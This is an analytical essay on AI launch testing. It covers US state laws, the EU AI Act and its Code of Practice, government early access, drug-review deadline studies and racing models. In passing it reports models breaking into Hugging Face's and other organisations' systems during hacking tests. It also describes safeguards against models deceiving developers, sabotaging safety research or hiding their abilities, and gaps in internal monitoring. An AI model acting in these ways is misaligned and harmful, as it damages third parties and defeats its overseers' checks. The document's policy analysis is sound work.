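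AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the companies it covers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reviews test results before a launch and uses outside evaluators. The state doesn't choose the tests or thresholds, and it doesn't set a minimum number of days for testing by staff or outside evaluators.

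SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a company wrote that biologists would test every new model for 20 days and then gave them 12, the attorney general could sue. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only "sufficient time." The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, as they already were before it passed.

A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so outsiders might not learn of the change until after a launch. Even so, this requirement makes it harder than before for a company to weaken its commitments without the public noticing.

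The law is much stricter about reports, which a company must publish "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card is enough if it contains this information. Google's 22-day delay in publishing a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a breach today if the model was above the computing threshold.

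Two of the law's definitions would settle disputes like those of 2025. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else for use, even if the developer calls it "experimental". Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Giving partners a preview to use for their own work probably does, so the legal deadline can fall before the public release.

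The other definition is of a frontier model. OpenAI declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Under SB 53, whether a model qualifies depends on the computing power used to train and fine-tune it, not on the company's opinion. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used, and a model trained more efficiently can be very capable without reaching the threshold. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

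SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law might protect an employee who asked for two more weeks to study a strange result in a bioweapons test, but probably not one whose concern was that a chatbot flattered its users.

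The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $10 billion and expects a new model to raise it by 5%. Each day of delay would cost it about $1.4 million in sales, more than the maximum fine for one violation. A company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and could expose internal messages.

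### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely resembles California's law. A large developer must follow its own framework and publish a report by the time it deploys a model.

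New York is stricter in some respects. The framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", and companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer also can't deploy a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's ownership and contact details, not its test results.

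Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for an annual outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The requirements to have a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, would have the company hire the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor would get access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, and would have to report any material departure from the law's requirements and explain the reasons for it. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

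An auditor could learn what journalists have had to get from anonymous sources, such as when testers received a model and which planned tests they skipped. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with its framework and the law, and doesn't have to test the model. If a framework sets no minimum testing time, a one-week test might not violate it. The audit is also annual, so a report on a rushed launch could come many months after the public started using the model.

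### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring testing directly. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate those models and deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the law.

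The European Commission can now demand documents, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and its *Article 92* page says it can request access to source code. The fine for a breach can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to give the Commission access is itself a reason for a fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, which would be hard to treat as a cost of launching early.

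The Act does not describe good testing in detail. For that, companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

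Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They don't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so Google could rely partly on an older model's results. But a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe" only if quick tests show that it scores no higher than the old one, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no other change that could make the new model materially more dangerous.

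The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but a signatory can't drop manipulation from its assessments because the code sets the list.

The company must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by launch. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company must also describe the access and other resources that testers received. If a launch is disputed, the report could give regulators a record that the public normally lacks.

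However, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. That is about three weeks, nearly as long as the public waited for Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A delay under the code is less serious than Google's because the company must finish its assessment before the launch and the regulator gets the main argument early.

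#### How long outside evaluators should get

The code requires companies to give testers enough time to design or adapt their evaluations, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods. This applies to a company's own staff and, through a separate clause, to independent outside evaluators.

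Twenty business days is therefore guidance on what "enough time" means, not a fixed minimum. The right period depends on the risk and on how new the method is. A company could argue that a hacking test it had already run on five models needed only a week. It would have a weaker case for spending only a week on a new test of whether a model deceives its users.

The period could also start before the model is close to its final form, because the work the code describes includes designing tests and repairing their software, which testers can do on an early checkpoint. On that reading, a company could provide 20 business days in total but give testers only one week with a near-final model. OpenAI's preparation for GPT-4o, with weeks of dry runs followed by a week of tests, might have come close to satisfying this provision.

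Companies can skip outside evaluation if the new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. They can also skip it if they searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the Act's duties already applied. That is far below 20 business days, but it doesn't prove a breach, because another evaluator may have had longer and the code doesn't require a company to give every outside evaluator the same access. The AI Office can ask for the dates, which would be better evidence than the scattered disclosures in system cards.

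### Early access for the US government

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for officials to design a voluntary arrangement for government access to certain new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. A model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

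Developers who take part can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release a model to other trusted partners. This is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still meet the order's terms. The order gives officials no power to delay the release if they find a problem, and it explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or approval.

The length of access was negotiated. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Nothing in the analysis suggests that anyone measured how long the tests would take. But there is also a security argument for a short limit, because some of the partners operate critical infrastructure and could use the model to repair their systems.

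### The government's interventions in June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from the market. It allowed them back on 1 July. Export controls normally restrict which goods and technologies can go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and Congress did not design them for testing AI models.

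At about the same time, the government made the request that led OpenAI to begin the release of GPT-5.6 with a two-week preview for selected partners. The government had published no penalty for refusing, but the preview began while Anthropic's models were still off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice, despite the order's wording. This seems right about the government's power, because in June it could keep a model off the market, which no state law allows a regulator to do in advance.

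The arrangement is a poor example of an outside requirement, though, because companies can't read the rule beforehand. A developer can schedule time for a test it knows it must pass, but has less idea what to prepare if it knows only that officials might object. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration would not disclose how the arrangement works, so the public can't tell how long officials test a model or whether they stop when the 30 days are over.

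The interventions show that a government can delay a leading company's model for two or three weeks. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, or about 13 business days, well short of the 20 business days that the EU code suggests for testing. It is unclear how much of that time anyone spent testing them.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned safeguards rather than the length of testing. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach the High level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of launching the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

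The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests. Internal experts and the Safety Advisory Group confirmed this view.

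OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the launch. A rule does little to restrain a release if the company can explain what the rule means in the same document that announces the release.

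OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks alone. So even under OpenAI's reading, its defence depended on tests it was still trying to improve.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, and the dispute led to no immediate penalty or official ruling. The state's later lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach is mainly about a different episode. Without a ruling, companies don't know whether courts will accept their interpretation of an unclear promise. The Midas Project's complaint about the late card for Grok 4.5 would be easier to decide because the law sets the deadline.

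The allegation still shows that SB 53 had an effect. In 2024, critics could only call a company hypocritical for breaking a promise, but in 2026 OpenAI had to argue that it had complied with the law, and it publicly explained its reasoning in detail. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be particularly embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

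### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger security throughout development.

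Both proposals address what went wrong in July. The reported request would take an important decision away from executives, but it would do little about a short testing window because it did not include a minimum testing time or a right for outsiders to test a model before launch. Under the proposed law, the two employees who complained about poor monitoring that year could have cited a legal duty.

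Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, warned that the new costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but he accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025. The duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so start-ups below that threshold do not have to pay for them. The objection would be stronger if California extended the duties to smaller firms.

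### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use its new powers in a major case for the first time. In October 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into other organisations' systems. On 5 December a Chinese news report, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (第一财经, 2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that formal investigations could begin that month. The next day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

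Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption excludes such tests. The Act generally regulates models that companies put on the market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. However, the code calls for signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the breach, also went on sale.

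If the exemption applies, European law would require companies to test their models before launch but leave them largely free to decide how safely to run the tests. Longer testing would then be a precaution that also carries an unregulated risk. If the exemption doesn't apply, companies may need to spend more of their preparation time on secure test environments. In either case, it would still be unclear how long testers should get with a model.

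### What happened when drug reviewers had deadlines

AI testing laws are too new for anyone to know whether legal duties stop launch dates from cutting tests short. Drug approval is the best-measured comparison. An American company can't sell a new drug until it has run clinical trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the results.

The law has also put drug reviewers under time pressure. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more staff. In return, the agency accepted time targets for its decisions, such as six months for a priority drug. The agency had to answer to Congress and the industry for its record of meeting these targets, though a drug was not automatically approved if the agency missed one.

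In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals piled up in the weeks just before review deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times to see which later had safety problems.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% confidence interval |
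|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. With an odds ratio of 5.5, if 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain. From the same 2% baseline, the confidence interval runs from under 3% to about 36%.

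The figures in the table also need caution because they predate a correction. FDA staff replied in the journal later that year, disputing the researchers' data and their conclusion that the deadlines had led to more safety problems. The researchers corrected errors in their data but stood by their main finding. The original figures are therefore better evidence of what the researchers first reported than of the true size of the effect.

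In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines may have cut short discussion late in the review. This makes the link between deadlines and safety problems more believable, although the evidence comes partly from the same researcher and concerns the same agency.

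Even a reliable link would not prove that hurrying caused the problems. Reviewers may decide quickly on simple drugs and take until the deadline over difficult ones, which would be more likely to cause problems anyway. The best evidence would come from similar drugs whose reviewers had different amounts of time for reasons unrelated to the drugs. Faster reviews also get useful drugs to sick people sooner, a benefit that a count of withdrawals leaves out.

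The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the FDA's deadline limited officials' time to review trials that the company had already finished, while an AI launch date can limit the tests themselves. The closest equivalent to the FDA's reviewers is a safety committee or government institute that receives the results shortly before a launch.

Still, the drug studies suggest that an AI testing law could guarantee that tests take place but leave reviewers too little time to judge the results. The 30-day limit in the American executive order carries this risk. If government testers got an unclear result on day 28, the order would give them no right to continue past the limit. An FDA reviewer in that position can decline to approve the drug and ask for more evidence, which keeps the drug off the market until the company provides it.

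## Does testing give way to deadlines without outside requirements? The argument step by step

Critics who want AI companies to have a legal duty to test, as drug companies do, argue that testing gives way to commercial deadlines unless someone outside the company requires it. That claim rests on five premises:

1. The episodes happened as people reported them.
2. Commercial deadlines caused them.
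3. They made testing less able to find danger.
4. They are typical of the industry.
5. Outside requirements would have prevented them.

If each of the five premises is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is only about 33%. A claim about the whole industry needs all five, but a lawmaker may not, since a rule against rushed tests could be worthwhile even if only one company rushes.

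### Did the episodes happen as reported?

The late model cards are the best-established evidence, because anyone can compare the dates. The single week of tests for GPT-4o is nearly as certain, since people defending OpenAI admitted it. METR said publicly that it had little time with o3. The Financial Times' comparison of months of testing with days is weaker evidence, because it relies on anonymous sources and uses GPT-4, an unusual case, as the baseline.

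There is less evidence of companies overriding staff to launch models. The best documented case is that of two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring, because reporters saw their messages. The testers' doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o were vague, and nobody has shown that the employees who wanted more time for GPT-5.2 were worried about safety. The most serious allegation, that Altman refused his safety staff more time before the GPT-4o launch, comes from lawsuits, and no court has ruled on it.

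### What one more day of testing is worth

A simple model shows why a company might stop testing too early even if nobody there is careless. Suppose the company can launch tomorrow or test for one more day. Let q be the chance that the extra day reveals a flaw that would otherwise do harm H. The company would bear only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and a day's delay costs it C. If it cares only about money, it tests on only while

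qsH > C

If q = 1%, H = $1 billion, s = 10% and C = $5 million, the extra day of testing is worth $1 million to the company and costs $5 million, so the company launches. But the day would have prevented $10 million of expected harm, twice its cost. With the same H, s and C, the company keeps testing only if the daily chance of finding the flaw is above 5%, while another day is worthwhile for society as a whole if that chance is above 0.5%.

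The chance q falls as testers search and find nothing, because each day without a finding is evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of containing the flaw, and that the flaw, if present, would take 60 days to find on average. A company that bore all the harm would search for 51 days before giving up. One that bore 80% of the harm would search for 31 days, and one that bore 10% wouldn't search at all.

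Changes in the law or the market alter s or C. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | What changes | Value of the day to the company | Cost of the day | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | — | $1 million | $5 million | Launch |
| Courts make the company pay for most of the harm | s rises to 60% | $6 million | $5 million | Test |
| A scandal would also drive away customers worth $300 million | s rises to 40% | $4 million | $5 million | Launch |
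| A rival launches a similar model that week | C rises to $20 million | $1 million | $20 million | Launch |
| The model is free, or the company can't serve new customers | C falls to $500,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | Test |

Liability is least effective against the worst disasters. A company worth $100 billion can pay for at most 10% of $1 trillion in damage, whatever a court orders. Reputation matters only if people can trace the harm to the company, which is easier for a hacked website than for a slow rise in loneliness.

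A rival's launch can lead a company to cut testing short even if it expects to pay for all the harm its model causes. Suppose one more day of testing would prevent $10 million of harm, but the delay would cost the company $20 million. The company would launch without it. Much of the $20 million would go to the rival, so the delay would cost society less than it cost the company. A rule that made both companies wait would remove most of the company's cost.

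The inequality also leaves out what happens after testers find a flaw. In the starting case, the flaw would cost the company $100 million if it did its full harm. If repairing it delayed the launch by more than 20 days, the repair would cost more than that. A company that cared only about money would then launch with the known flaw, so it would have had no financial reason to look for it.

Nobody has published real values for these quantities. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The companies' leaders and staff also care about more than money. The model therefore shows that an incentive exists, but not that it caused any particular episode.

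The best evidence that testing gave way to deadlines is the executives' reply to the 2026 emails, in which they gave the release date as their reason. The GPT-4o case is also fairly strong evidence, since OpenAI's leaders set a May launch and the tests had to fit that schedule. For o3, anonymous testers blamed competition for the shorter testing, while OpenAI credited automation, and both could be right. Google attributed the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro to its policy on experimental models. The April 2025 update is the weakest evidence, because OpenAI apparently had no public date to meet and was misled by good results from users.

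### What happens when companies race

The cost-of-delay model represents a rival only as an amount added to C, but the rival is making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes what happens when every team responds to the others.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions p between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus precautions wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

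Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same p, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth pe to it, so it gains εpe/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. No team wants to change its precautions once the gain equals the loss, which happens when

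p = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1, where dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all |
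|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in all these cases. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team's precautions equal its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1, so it is careful only to the extent that it is ahead. Similarly, under Anthropic's revised policy, the company's willingness to delay depends partly on its lead.

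The model assumes one race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down and teams can't respond to each other's moves or make agreements. It fits a contest for a single decisive breakthrough better than a decision about whether to test a chatbot for another week. AI companies launch models every few months or even weeks, and a company that falls behind on one launch can catch up with a later one. OpenAI, for example, stayed among the leaders after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

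*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down and react to each other over time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is intermediate, the firms may race or hold back together, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. Both firms have a reason to hold back even if no government requires it, because speeding up can provoke the other to do the same.

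This result weakens the claim that companies will never restrain themselves. It also suggests they are most likely to show restraint when a danger could destroy their own business. A chatbot that flatters lonely users doesn't threaten every AI company's survival, so mutual fear among companies would do little to lengthen its testing.

The two models differ on how knowing a rival's capability affects risk-taking. In the older one, it usually makes teams take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Their assumption is more realistic for AI companies, which watch one another continually and can change their plans.

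Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also provide some experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired people in a game and had each player choose Safe or Unsafe development every round. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

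The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often if the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.9 times as high in one version. The evidence that players who fell behind took more risks was weaker.

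If executives behave like these players, raising s through liability may do less than the cost-of-delay model predicts, and a rival's behaviour may do more. But unplanned analyses often find patterns that later studies fail to repeat. The players also risked only their own winnings in a short game, whereas an AI company has lawyers, safety staff and months to plan.

### Did the shorter tests find less?

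The detection arithmetic gives good reason to expect that they did, at least for new kinds of failure and for chains of experiments. METR's warning that its o3 results were probably too low also supports this.

Even so, none of the episodes includes a documented danger that testers missed because they ran out of time. The lawsuits over GPT-4o mostly concern harms that the week of tests was not designed to find. OpenAI missed the flattery in the April 2025 update because it had no test for flattery. Publishing a report late also doesn't weaken the tests that were completed.

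The lack of a disaster is weak evidence that short tests are harmless. Suppose, as an invented example, that short tests double the risk of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2% per launch. The chance of no disaster in 30 launches would be 97% at the lower risk and 94% at the higher one, so a record without disasters would be likely either way.

Lack of time may be only part of the problem. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argued that companies design tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. If so, doubling the testing time might mostly produce more of the same reassuring results. They also pointed out that some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, build up over months of use and can't appear in a fixed test before release. They based their argument on incentives and comparisons with other industries, and didn't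 measure how well any AI company's tests worked.

### Are the episodes typical?

Leaks are a biased sample of launches. Suppose journalists learn of five rushed launches among 50 major releases. If every rushed launch leaks, 10% of releases were rushed. If only one in four leaks, about 40% were. Nobody knows how often rushed launches leak, so the number of stories is weak evidence of how common rushed launches are.

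All three possible overrides since 2025 concern OpenAI, as do the best-known reports of short tests. OpenAI may rush more often than its rivals, or its rushed launches may be more likely to become public, since it has far more users than most rivals, attracts more reporters and has lost many safety researchers who were willing to speak.

OpenAI also has two of the three clearest cases of a company holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra and the open-weight model. This suggests that attention and disclosure explain at least part of its share of the bad cases.

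The lack of leaks from Meta or Moonshot AI is weak evidence that either company tests carefully. A company with few safety staff has few people who might complain, and if it never promised particular tests, they have no broken promise to report. The lack of public complaints about many releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is also weak evidence that those releases were tested carefully.

Companies also show some restraint that outsiders don't see. If a company postpones an internal launch date by two weeks because a tester asked for more time, outsiders may never learn that there was an earlier date. Companies are more likely to announce a delay if it is too large to hide or makes them look responsible.

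Counts of harm can't settle the question either. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and they consider these figures severe underestimates. But many more people were using AI by 2025, and the figures cover incidents of all kinds and aren't linked to how long each model was tested.

Nobody has studied a fair sample of releases, which would start with a list of every frontier model released in a year, chosen without knowing which had caused complaints. Researchers would then collect the date testers received a near-final version, the date of the launch decision and any request for more time. The closest substitute is miclchen's collection of disclosed testing periods, which doesn't depend on scandals. In it, outside evaluators at both OpenAI and Anthropic had between a few days and about four weeks, so short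 outside tests look fairly typical of those two companies. Three companies had late reports in 2025, though two have since improved, and the only good evidence of an override comes from one of them.

### Which rules would have made a difference?

The existing rules would have helped with some kinds of episode much more than others.

| Episode | Most relevant rule | Would it have changed the outcome? |
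|---|---|---|
| One week of tests for GPT-4o | The EU code's example of 20 business days | Possibly, if the weeks of rehearsal didn't count |
| Short outside access to o3 | The same guidance for outside evaluators | Probably, for at least one evaluator |
| Late cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | California's launch-day deadline | Yes, if the models were above the computing threshold |
| The flattering GPT-4o update | The EU code's duty to assess harmful manipulation | Doubtful, because OpenAI lacked the right test |
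| The reply to the 2026 emails | The monitoring duty OpenAI later asked California to adopt | Perhaps, if someone outside checked the monitoring |

It is hard to credit California's law with getting model cards published on time, though this looks like regulation's easiest success. OpenAI and Google each published a major model's card on launch day in 2025, before the law took effect. They may have been preparing for the law or responding to public criticism, which can work without one. After the law took effect, xAI's successor was still late with the card for Grok 4.5.

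OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, while California's law applied. That law, which covers frameworks and reports, did not prevent a failure of monitoring inside the company. The drug-deadline studies suggest that a legal duty to review evidence may also not give reviewers enough time to do it well.

The cases in which companies held models back disprove the strictest version of the claim. No law forced OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, although an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press described new pressure on companies to answer for how people might misuse their models. But that case shows only that a bad result can stop a launch. The argument about deadlines mainly concerns the earlier stage, when testers have found nothing yet and want more time to look, and the company has to guess whether a flaw exists. A company could respond well to bad results and still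 give its testers too little time to find them.

The best theoretical case for an outside requirement is that it binds rivals too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main scenario, racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research speed, they take 69 months and the chance drops to about 4%. If one company alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so much of the benefit is lost.

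Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The model also covers years of development rather than the last weeks before a launch. But the comparison between one cautious company and a rule for all companies also applies to testing, because a company that waits alone bears the full disadvantage of its delay.

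OpenAI now makes a similar argument. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes that all frontier developers accept limits on how capable AI can become relative to people, partly so that cautious companies aren't left behind. As Constantin noted, the proposal doesn't state who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it also sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so it isn't an outside requirement.

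If each day of delay costs a company $5 million, a fixed waiting period of 20 business days, or about four weeks, would cost it $140 million per launch. That is reasonable if each day prevents $10 million of expected harm, but wasteful for a minor update with a hundredth of the risk. The EU code partly deals with this by exempting models that are similarly safe to earlier ones. The company makes the first judgement about which models are exempt, so outside checks on its reasoning matter as much as the number of days.

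### The case for learning from gradual release

Some people at AI companies reject the idea that more testing before launch is the best way to find danger. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by March 2025, argues their position. The company once expected a single sudden leap to highly capable AI, and it held back its 2019 model GPT-2 with what it later saw as outsized caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. OpenAI concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because a company learns how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, and society gets time to adapt.

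The company's later experience supports part of this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to its long-running model after staff use exposed failures that tests had missed, then wrote new tests based on those failures. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to do better. When it replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

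In the cost-of-delay model, real use can raise q, because a million users will try more kinds of request in a day than 50 testers will in a month. Real use is especially useful for finding the slow harms that Williams and Scurrell describe, which no short test can reveal.

In the best-known reply, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that OpenAI's post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If a company follows that rule, cutting tests makes a launch easier because testers have less time to find such evidence, whereas cutting tests makes a launch harder if the company must show that the model is safe.

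The argument also depends on each model being only a small step beyond the last. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so experience with earlier models was a poor guide to it. OpenAI itself called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Steps may also seem larger to the public when companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

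Monitoring works only if someone acts on the findings, and companies face the same incentives after a launch as before it. A company that withdraws a popular model loses sales until it brings the model back. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days, but it had a good one ready and the newer version's flattery was obvious. With a subtler problem and no easy replacement, executives would have to weigh a danger they were unsure of against the certainty of lost sales.

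### The case that tests before release come too late

Other critics think the focus on launch dates is misplaced, because danger begins when a company uses a model internally. Charnock and colleagues argue this in their paper on embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They note that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate their own research, so a model can reach sensitive systems long before it has a launch date.

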